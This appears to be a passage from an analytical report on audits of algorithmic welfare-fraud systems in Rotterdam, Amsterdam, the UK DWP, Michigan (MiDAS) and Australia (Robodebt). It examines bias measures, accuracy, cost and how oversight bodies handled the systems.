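Comparing the groups' scores can mislead if the groups also differ in other ways. So the journalists also made two copies of the whole dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores then comes from gender alone. They did the same for other characteristics.

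The results for parents show why both comparisons are needed. Parents appeared among the people flagged about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the journalists changed only parenthood, having one child made a person 1.09 times as likely to be flagged, so most of the gap came from other traits that parents share. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged when only gender changed. Language had a larger effect, as changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a flag 2.2 times as likely. A dataset in which everyone was a migrant mother had more than five times as many flags as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man, though some of these hypothetical people had combinations of traits that may not exist in reality.

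Age had the largest effect of any single input, and younger people scored higher. The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880.

The model was also inaccurate. The city's evaluation found that it was 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right. Random checks found irregularities in about 21% of recipients, so a model 50% better would find them in roughly 32% of the people it selected. But about two-thirds of the people called in would still have no irregularities.

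### A risk of bias and a difference in scores

The auditors' findings are consistent with the journalists'. The auditors asked whether the city had its algorithms under control. They didn't need to run the model, because a suspicious variable and a lack of safeguards were enough for a finding. They therefore reported a chance of bias in their published conclusions and gave no scores for different groups.

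Access probably doesn't explain the difference, since audit offices can usually demand records and the city says it was completely open with both inquiries. The auditors might have got a measurement with little work, because the city's code already contained a script that tested whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script.

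In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that a close look at the model's categories could have revealed its biases before the city used it. The audit partly supports this, since the auditors identified the language problem without running the model. But a list of variables doesn't show how much each one affects the score. Being single was also on the list, and it had little effect.

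The journalists could not show that the higher scores were wrong. If young people had more irregularities, an accurate model would give them higher scores. The journalists had no data on who in the training set had an irregularity, so they could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men, or good and poor speakers of Dutch. The city could have made this comparison, because it had the results of its investigations, including some of people it had picked at random. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

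Even an accurate model would not settle which characteristics a city may use. El Aazani and colleagues would rule out low literacy, postcode, gender and number of children, but would allow age, the input with the most influence on the score. They also thought the model was too complex for the city to explain to people why they had been selected, and recommended using random samples alongside any profiling to break feedback loops.

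### When and why the city stopped

Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, and in 2023 it stopped developing a successor, as it told the council that June. The city executive confirmed this in its answer of September 2023. Lighthouse Reports also says that the city put the model on hold in mid-2021, but Van Schie and colleagues write that Rotterdam discontinued it in 2023, after the journalists' report.

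The journalists cannot have caused the suspension, because the city only agreed to give them the model in autumn 2022, after the suspension. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the variables four times and still could not get rid of the bias. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the WIRED article, instead attributes the suspension to a critical external ethics review commissioned by the Dutch government. The Rotterdam audit was also critical and appeared a few months before the suspension, but it came from the city's own audit office. Most likely the city's tests and outside criticism both played a part. The journalists' work may have contributed to the decision on the successor, which came three months after they published.

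### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam was developing its own model at the time and tried to avoid these faults. The model screened new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated and avoid bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for its Amsterdam investigation, the model used only 15 inputs, excluding gender and nationality, and a technique chosen because people can follow how it calculates a score. Some critics objected to the whole idea. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart told the Pulitzer Center he was shocked to learn that an algorithm would assess every applicant.

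The city first ran the model on past applications and had staff check the results, with no consequences for the applicants. It then had to decide what "fair" meant, and the answer changed with the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
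| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Better programming cannot remove this conflict, because an imperfect model cannot treat both groups equally on every measure when the share of applicants judged to need investigation differs between them. In these data, staff judged that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigation.

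Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had needed it. For applicants who had not needed investigation, it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

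From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved it in late November.

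Amsterdam had addressed several of the criticisms made of Rotterdam by documenting its choices, testing for bias and stopping when the results were poor. But it still trained the model on past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have kept the model from flagging too many people, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

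One three-month pilot cannot show that a fair model is impossible, or whether caseworkers would have been fairer. In an earlier comparison, caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men. The model replaced their screening entirely during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. Rotterdam's 2017 pilot included a control group, but nobody used it to check for bias.

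## The UK's model for flagging benefit-advance fraud

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. It uses a machine-learning model to flag the requests that look most like fraud, and a caseworker then decides whether to pay. Unlike the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, this one is still in use.

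The Department for Work and Pensions trained the model on past requests and their outcomes. The model estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent, and if this is above a threshold, the department withholds payment until a caseworker has reviewed the evidence. The department's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes two precautions. Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model flagged the request, and the department mixes in other requests as a control group. The department adds the outcomes of these reviews to the training data. As in Rotterdam, a model that learns from the cases it selects can reinforce its own mistakes, but the control group includes some low-risk requests chosen at random, which should reveal some of the fraud the model misses.

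### How an audit of accounts reached an algorithm

The National Audit Office came to this algorithm through its yearly audit of the department's accounts. Besides checking the figures, the auditors must say whether the department spent the money as Parliament intended. A benefit paid to someone who is not entitled to it fails that test. If such payments exceed about 1% of spending, the head of the office "qualifies" the audit opinion, which means formally recording an exception. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) contains the 38th qualification in a row, for a year in which the department overpaid about £9.9 billion. The auditors therefore have reason every year to ask what the department is doing about fraud.

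The department used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance, and then began taking requests online. The auditors reported in 2020 that the online service had attracted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98–147 million, in a year and a half (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The model was one of several controls the department introduced in response. The auditors have given two dates for its first use, 2021–22 and May 2022.

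The accounts report for 2022–23 covered the model and four similar ones the department was piloting. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* lists the pilots' targets as undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing costs. The department had tested its models for uneven effects by age, gender and pregnancy. In the National Audit Office's *DWP use of AI to prevent fraud* (2023), a member of the public summarises the results as largely inconclusive, with some evidence of bias involving older claimants.

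The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) covers the models again, as part of a performance audit of all the department's work against overpayments. The advances model was still the only one in live use. Three of the pilots were still in development, and housing was no longer on the list. The department was also working on a new model to find errors in existing claims.

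### Comparing flags with refusals

The department's main fairness test is in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment it published in July 2025. For each group of claimants, the department calculated two rates:

- the flag rate, which is the share of the group's requests that the model flagged
- the refusal rate, which is the share of those flagged requests that a caseworker then refused

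It divided each rate by the same rate for the largest group, so a result of 2 means "twice as likely as the largest group". It treated differences as too small to matter much when the result was between 0.80 and 1.25.

A high flag rate alone does not show that a model is unfair, since fraud may be more common among requests that appear to come from that group. (Fraudsters often lie about who they are, so this need not reflect on the group's real members.) The refusal rate helps to show whether the extra flags were justified. Suppose two groups have these results:

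| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Refused after review | 100 (20% of flags) | 100 (10% of flags) |
| Flagged but then paid | 400 | 900 |

The model flags group B twice as often as group A, but caseworkers refuse the same number of requests in each group. A flag is therefore half as likely to be right in B as in A, which means the model flags people in B on weaker grounds. As a result, 900 people in B have to find extra evidence for a payment they were due, compared with 400 in A.

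The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that it uses averages. Suppose the model flags every request with at least a 10% chance of fraud, and group A includes a criminal gang's crude forgeries. A larger share of the flags in group A will be correct, even though both groups face the same threshold. A low refusal rate among a group's flagged requests therefore shows that the grounds for flagging them were weaker on average, but not that the model applies a stricter rule to that group.

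The other weakness is that the department counts every refusal as a correct flag, so an honest claimant who could not produce the right document would count as a detected fraud. If caseworkers were more suspicious of some groups than others, their bias would make the model look more accurate for those groups.

### The results for 2024–25

The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025:

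| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
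| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Claimants aged 45 and over match group B in the example. The model flagged people aged 55–65 almost three times as often as those aged 35–44, but flags on the older group were 58% as likely to end in a refusal. The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less reliable, because people of that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data. Age is also an input to the model, because it can affect the size of an advance.

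The department accepted that the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals needed attention and promised to retrain the model. It called the results for couples and for people who reported an illness "good" because each group's two figures were both below 1. But that test shows only whether the two figures are on the same side of 1. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single people, yet a flagged couple was about a quarter as likely to be refused as a flagged single person. By the reasoning in the example, couples were flagged on much weaker grounds. Relative to each group's comparison group, flags on people with an illness were slightly less accurate than flags on 55–65-year-olds, which the department wanted to correct.

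By contrast, caseworkers refused flagged requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, and the small difference could be due to chance. The flags were therefore about equally well founded for both groups, but the model still put more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals as of UK nationals through a needless check. Amsterdam faced the same conflict between measures of fairness.

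The National Audit Office reported the problems with age and nationality and described both affected groups as over-referred. It did not mention the results for couples or people with an illness, although these were in the same published tables.

The department could test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. It had too little data on the other eight, which include race, sex, disability, religion and whether someone is married or pregnant. Claimants are asked about these when they apply, but answering is optional. The department analyses a group's answers only if at least 70% of the group gave usable ones, and too few flagged claimants did. It warned that being in a couple is not the same as being married, and that reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled in law, so neither result can stand in for a protected characteristic.

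The threshold is reasonable, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. But it leaves the most sensitive questions unanswered while response rates stay low. In evidence quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department could still follow up a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and try harder to get answers from them.

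### The case for keeping the model

The department concluded that there was "minimal concern" of unfair treatment and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It based this mainly on the model's performance compared with random selection, human review and the short delay. It saw the alternatives as doing nothing about fraud or demanding evidence from everybody.

The model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. That is better than the 1.5 times Rotterdam claimed for its model, but the underlying rates are needed to know how often a flag is right. If 3% of all requests deserved refusal, about 9% of flagged requests would, rising to 29% if 10% of all requests did. Flags would be right more often than wrong only if more than 17% of requests deserved refusal. The department's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances is £60 million a year, or 7.5%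 of the money it paid out. This excludes fraud that its controls stopped, but it suggests that most people flagged were entitled to their advance.

The Department for Work and Pensions also describes its random sample confusingly, stating that it combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could not be higher than 2, because half of the comparison group would be flagged requests. So a ratio of 2.9 makes sense only if the department drew the same percentage of each group or adjusted for their actual numbers.

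Human review is better designed here than in the Dutch probation service, where officers saw the risk score just before recording their own judgement. UK caseworkers don't know the score, so they can't simply adopt it. Refusing an advance also doesn't stop the claimant from asking again or from getting Universal Credit itself. But the review itself burdens claimants, because it requires them to find more evidence.

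Half of the flagged requests that caseworkers approved were paid within a day, while unflagged requests were usually paid the same day. This median does not show how long the longest waits were, and it excludes honest people whose requests were refused because they could not prove their case.

Despite such safeguards, the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that takes up the audit office's reports, said in January 2025 that it was still concerned about the effect on protected groups and vulnerable people. It had repeatedly warned that machine learning could delay or reduce legitimate claims. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the model is proportionate. Its researcher Caroline Selman told Trendall that the department justifies the model partly by the size of the fraud problem, but that the model has caught very little of that fraud.

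### The saving and the cost

The National Audit Office gives most of the figures needed to judge that objection:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated saving from the model, April 2022 to March 2025 | £4.4 million |
| Earmarked funding for data and analytics, same period | £73 million |
| Estimated saving from all the department's counter-fraud work, same period | £4.5 billion |
| Estimated overpayments of all benefits, 2024–25 alone | £9.5 billion |

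The model produced about a thousandth of the department's counter-fraud savings. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told the committee in a letter that the model's saving came from roughly 7,000 refused requests. That is about £630 per refusal, slightly more than the average advance of about £570, so the estimate appears to count the full value of each refused advance. It would be too high if some of the refused applicants were honest or got an advance on a second attempt, and too low if the model deterred fraudsters from applying.

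Nobody knows whether the model saves more than it costs. The department told the auditors that it could not separate the model's costs from its other spending on analytics. The £73 million also paid for other work, but if more than 6% of it went on the model, the model cost more than it directly saved, even before counting caseworkers' time. The auditors nevertheless called the department's use of machine learning innovative and encouraged it to do more, "taking account of cost-effectiveness". None of their six recommendations was about fairness.

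The department argues that the model was part of a wider set of controls that more than halved advance fraud. Its estimates of the yearly loss fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap so much that the loss could have fallen sharply or hardly at all, and they don't separate the model's effect from that of the other controls.

Schofield admitted that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of requests are fraudulent, according to *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter. But the department must have some estimate of that share among the requests the model scores, because the figure of 2.9 compares flagged requests with a random sample. Publishing the two rates behind that figure would show what share of flags are wrong.

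The auditors cite the department as their source for the saving, the accuracy figure and the fairness results. An audit office can legally draw its own sample of flagged requests, reread the files and judge whether each refusal was justified. This would test the number on which all the others depend.

### How the results became public

In July 2023, soon after the accounts report for 2022–23 appeared, a member of the public asked the National Audit Office for the documents behind its findings on the models, including the fairness results. The office refused, saying that the department had supplied the material in confidence and that releasing it would make audited bodies less willing to cooperate. It said these bodies already "regularly challenge" its right of access. This is a serious argument, since an auditor that has to enforce that right each time will work slowly. But the refusal left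 the public with only the auditors' short summary and no way to check it.

The department carried out a fuller fairness analysis in early 2024 but kept it private, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. In its annual report, it said only that the results raised no immediate concerns. The Public Law Project then obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the 11-page analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

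The Public Accounts Committee recommended in January 2025 that the department share its results. The department briefed the committee's members in private that June and published the new assessment on 17 July. Several steps contributed to the publication. The audit documented that the tests existed, the charity showed that the reassuring summary had left out much, and the committee could demand an answer in public. The first full set of results came about two years after the first request.

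Disclosure is still partial. The transparency record, published in December 2025, withholds 17 fields, including the model's name, its design and the number of requests it handles. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of requests at almost a million a year and reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Selman points out that people can appeal when a public body refuses a freedom of information request, but not when it withholds part of a transparency record.

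Readers can work out some of the withheld facts from the published ones. No group's flag rate can exceed 100%, so if the rate for people aged 66 and over was 49 times the rate for those aged 35–44, the model flagged at most about 2% of requests from the younger group. By the same calculation, it flagged no more than about 6% in any other age group. These limits seem unlikely to help a fraudster.

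### Developments in 2026

The accounts report of July 2026 does not mention the model or machine learning. This is understandable in an audit of accounts, because a saving of about £1.5 million a year is tiny compared with £9.9 billion in overpayments. But it also shows that auditing accounts is a limited way to scrutinise algorithms, because auditors focus on large sums and a model can affect many thousands of people without visibly changing the accounts.

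At about the same time, the IMA, a watchdog that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, relied on the auditors' work when it looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA closed the case in August with no further action. The IMA had visited the department, seen confidential information and was satisfied that nationality was not an input. It also drew on the department's fairness assessment, the transparency record and an audit office report on the accounts.

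Several of these assurances rely on the department's own statistics, so they do not independently confirm each other. Leaving nationality out of the inputs does not prevent unequal results, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The fairness assessment shows that the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. The IMA may still be right about EU citizens, but the published figures do not separate them from other non-UK nationals.

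The department does not appear to have published a newer fairness assessment, so there is no public evidence on whether retraining narrowed the gaps. It did send the Public Accounts Committee an "effectiveness assessment" of the model in July, which the committee released in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures. The answer is accurate only in a narrow sense, because the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review. Rotterdam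 made a similar distinction when it insisted that its re-examinations were not fraud investigations.

The department is now testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. This could affect far more people, since staff and contractors carried out 924,000 such reviews in 2024–25. They chose most cases with simple rules and some at random. They found errors in 20% of the claims, compared with 24% in the separate random sample the department uses for its fraud statistics. The department told the auditors that the two figures are not comparable, because the statistics count errors as small as 10p and the reviews look for larger ones. According to the department's own equality analysis, targeting raised the share of claims found to be wrong by about 12 percentage points.

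## Automated decisions on benefit eligibility and debt in Michigan and Australia

The benefit models in Rotterdam and Britain picked out cases for a person to check. Michigan and Australia built systems that also decided, often without anyone looking at the case, that people had committed fraud or owed the government money, and then notified them. Both systems compared records from different sources and applied fixed rules to the differences, without using machine learning. State auditors examined Michigan's system. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints and can only recommend changes, examined Australia's, and the government kept using it for more than two years afterwards.

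### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency collects unemployment taxes from employers and pays benefits to people who lose their jobs. In October 2013 it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), hoping for better service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The $47 million system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud.

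MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. A federal appeals court summarised the account of claimants who sued over the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The claimants said that when MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and recorded the discrepancy as fraud if no answer came within ten days. They also alleged that it sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over all its weeks, which made people who had worked for only part of the quarter seem to have hidden income.

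Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent. Many people may never have seen the messages, which went to online accounts that few of them used, according to *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* by the Michigan AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. MiDAS also often issued fraud accusations without all the necessary information because of a fault in importing data, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

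The agency fined some innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. IEEE Spectrum reports that people accused by mistake filed for bankruptcy, lost their houses or became homeless.

### Three different counts of wrong accusations

The state's audit office published a performance audit, Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), in February 2016. Its figures on appeals often appear next to figures from the agency's own later review, but the two measure different things:

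| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State auditors, February 2016 | Appeals against fraud findings that the agency won | 8% |
| State auditors, February 2016 | Other appeals that the agency won | 21% |
| The agency, December 2016 | Fraud findings that were wrong, among the first cases it reviewed | 93% |

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) infers a "92% error rate" for MiDAS from the auditors' finding that the agency won 8% of appeals. That does not follow, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. For example, the agency might accuse 1,000 people, half of them wrongly. If 100 innocent people appeal and win, and nine guilty people appeal and lose, the agency wins about 8% of appeals, although only 50% of its accusations were wrong.

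In a second audit, published in April 2016, the auditors reported that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud, so those people, including many who were innocent, could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better. People who did appeal faced long waits. The backlog reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

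The agency's review is better evidence on the error rate, because its staff re-examined the cases and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own mistakes. The blog Boing Boing (2016) reported that the review had found more than 20,000 wrong accusations and that another 30,000 cases were still waiting. The 93% error rate therefore applied to roughly 22,000 of about 52,000 cases. IEEE Spectrum later reported that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused between October 2013 and September 2015. If all these counts refer to the same set of cases, about half of the remaining 30,000 accusations were wrong, and about two thirds of the total. That is still a serious failure, but 93% is probably too high for the system as a whole.

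The agency said it generally agreed with the February audit and had already begun to make changes. In autumn 2015, before either audit came out, it had promised that employees would double-check the system's fraud findings. The audits therefore documented the failure publicly but may have played little part in ending fully automatic accusations.

The courts dealt mainly with compensation. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state settled the case for $20 million later that year, though legislators had earlier promised to seek at least $30 million.

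### Later audits in Michigan

The agency kept MiDAS, and state auditors later found that the agency had also erred in the opposite direction, setting fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time over a 20-month period, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. They reported that it might have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. The agency had not programmed the software correctly. The auditors also checked 25 cases of misrepresentation by hand and found a missing or inaccurate penalty in 21 of them (84%). Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about two thirds to 95%.

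The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) replied to another fraud audit that December and blamed much of its trouble on MiDAS, the ageing computer system it had used for ten years.

The most recent audit of Michigan's unemployment benefits is part of the state's "single audit", a yearly check on whether a state has spent federal money according to federal rules. In June 2026 the Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) gave the unemployment insurance programme a qualified opinion for the year to September 2025. It made four findings and called the amount of money in question "undeterminable". It also gave several other programmes qualified opinions, but with $0 in question. Such an audit covers the work of staff as well as software, so the result does not measure how often automated decisions are wrong.

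### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's Online Compliance Intervention, popularly known as "Robodebt", was meant to identify people who had been overpaid benefits because they had not declared all their earnings. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. The software compared the earnings people had declared while on benefits with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office.

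Australian law bases most working-age benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office normally has only a total for the year. To get fortnightly figures, the software divided the total evenly over the period of employment.

Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefits. The year's total is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

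| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

This person declared everything correctly and received the right benefit, but seems to owe 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. A 10% recovery fee could add another A$585.

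The example assumes that the employer told the tax office that the job lasted the whole year. If the employer had given the right dates, the software would have averaged only over the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers often had little reason to be exact. A student who worked for two weeks in each holiday might appear in the records as employed from the first holiday to the last. Even correct dates didn't help casual workers whose pay varied from fortnight to fortnight.

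Averaging can also make a debt too small if someone hid high earnings in the fortnights when they received benefits. The department had never modelled how often the debts it calculated were too high or too low.

### Averaging as a last resort

The department had used averaging before, but under stricter conditions. Each year it found about 300,000 discrepancies and investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after officers had tried every possible way to find the person's actual income, and warned that the result might be wrong.

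Under Robodebt the department stopped asking employers about people's income. It sent people a letter, often to an online account or an old address, and gave them 21 days to confirm their income online. If they did not reply after a reminder, the software averaged the tax data and issued a debt notice. The software also averaged the income of people who went online and accepted the yearly total, which many did because the total was correct. The department expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as before.

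Officials continued to call averaging a "last resort", but they had dropped the inquiries to employers, the most reliable of the steps that were supposed to come first.

### What the Ombudsman examined

The office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which covers Australia's federal government, received hundreds of complaints about the scheme and opened an investigation in January 2017. The department paused the scheme while it made improvements. The acting Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), published the investigation's results in April in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*.

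Glenn's staff investigated individual complaints, visited the department, read its documents and met community groups and other oversight bodies, including the national audit office. They found that letters had left out the phone number of the team that could help, and that neither the letters nor the website clearly explained averaging. They thought it unfair to expect people to find payslips from up to seven years earlier.

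The report also contains strong evidence that the debts were often wrong. In six of the cases it describes, the department recalculated the debt after the person complained or sent in more information, and the total fell from about A$20,600 to about A$1,700. One woman's debt of A$5,874.53 was reduced to zero. Her former employer had told the tax office that she worked there all year, although the department had confirmed with the same employer in 2010 that she had left in November. These cases show how the errors arose but not their average size, because people with inflated debts are more likely to complain.

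Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department) at the time. This is true only in the sense that the software did its sums correctly. It had no information about what people earned each fortnight, so it used an assumption.

Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of people the department contacted turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the old process. He rightly objected to critics calling this an error rate, since these people had explained the discrepancy before any debt arose. But the similarity is less reassuring than it looks, because officers under the old process had usually sought evidence before deciding that the other 80% owed money, while under the new one the 80% included people who had never replied. The department was also now reviewing lower-risk cases, so it should have cleared a larger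 share of people. In its 2015 pilot, about 30% of cases had ended without a debt.

Glenn suggested that the department test a large sample of debts and made eight recommendations, most of them about letters, help for vulnerable people and gathering evidence. The department accepted all eight. His office did not recalculate a sample of debts from payslips itself, which would have measured the size of the problem.

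### The missing answer on legality

The report explains that the law uses fortnightly income and that tax data are not detailed enough to assess it accurately. Glenn did not say whether the government could lawfully demand money based on an average. The only legal question he explicitly left to the courts concerned the recovery fee.

The omission was deliberate. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, an earlier draft included a passage on legality, and Glenn's staff were not convinced by the legal advice from the Department of Social Services. Glenn later explained that he chose not to comment because he could not reach a clear conclusion either way.

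The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, thought this was the wrong choice. Glenn could have commissioned outside legal advice or recommended that the department get some. Failing that, he could have published the doubts. The commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because supporters of the scheme could use it to deflect criticism.

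Glenn's wording contributed to this. He wrote that the software's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". In context, the sentence is about how the software treated different kinds of income, such as leave pay and allowances. But even the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved in the scheme, summarises the report as finding that the scheme complied with the law.

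### How the departments dealt with the Ombudsman

The Department of Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2017, with the investigation under way, it asked its lawyers whether averaging was lawful as a last resort. They said yes in a few lines of general advice that did not consider where the income data came from. The royal commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that the lawyer had been under pressure.

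The Ombudsman's office asked in February for any legal advice on averaging. Emails quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show that officials first planned to send only the favourable advice from 2017. The lawyer who had written it found the 2014 advice and told them that the request covered both. The department eventually sent both, but claimed that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier version of the plan. According to the royal commission, this was false. Officials deliberately withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the claim.

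An official at the Department of Human Services saw an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report" by supplying wording that the Ombudsman's hurried staff could paste in. Departments normally correct mistakes in a draft, and officials believed this one contained many, but a senior colleague also wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that both departments "acted to deceive the Ombudsman’s office" and blocked one of the best chances to stop the scheme. Both had given incomplete answers and withheld key documents.

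The two inquiries reached partly different conclusions about the people involved. The royal commission, in a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026, found that two senior officials at the Department of Social Services, Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed about Wilson and called her conduct corrupt, but it cleared Halbert of corruption. It also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, had corruptly misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 by hiding the plan to use averaging. It cleared the other three people, including Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

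The deception explains only part of the failure. Glenn's staff already knew that the law required fortnightly income, that the software often had only an average, and that the department had called averaging unreliable in its own guidelines. They also doubted the legal advice they had seen. The missing papers would have made the case against the scheme much stronger, but they had enough without them to raise the question publicly.

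### The end of the scheme and the Ombudsman's new powers

The scheme resumed after Glenn's report. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) followed up on the eight recommendations and welcomed the "significant progress". Five months later the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and it ended in 2020.

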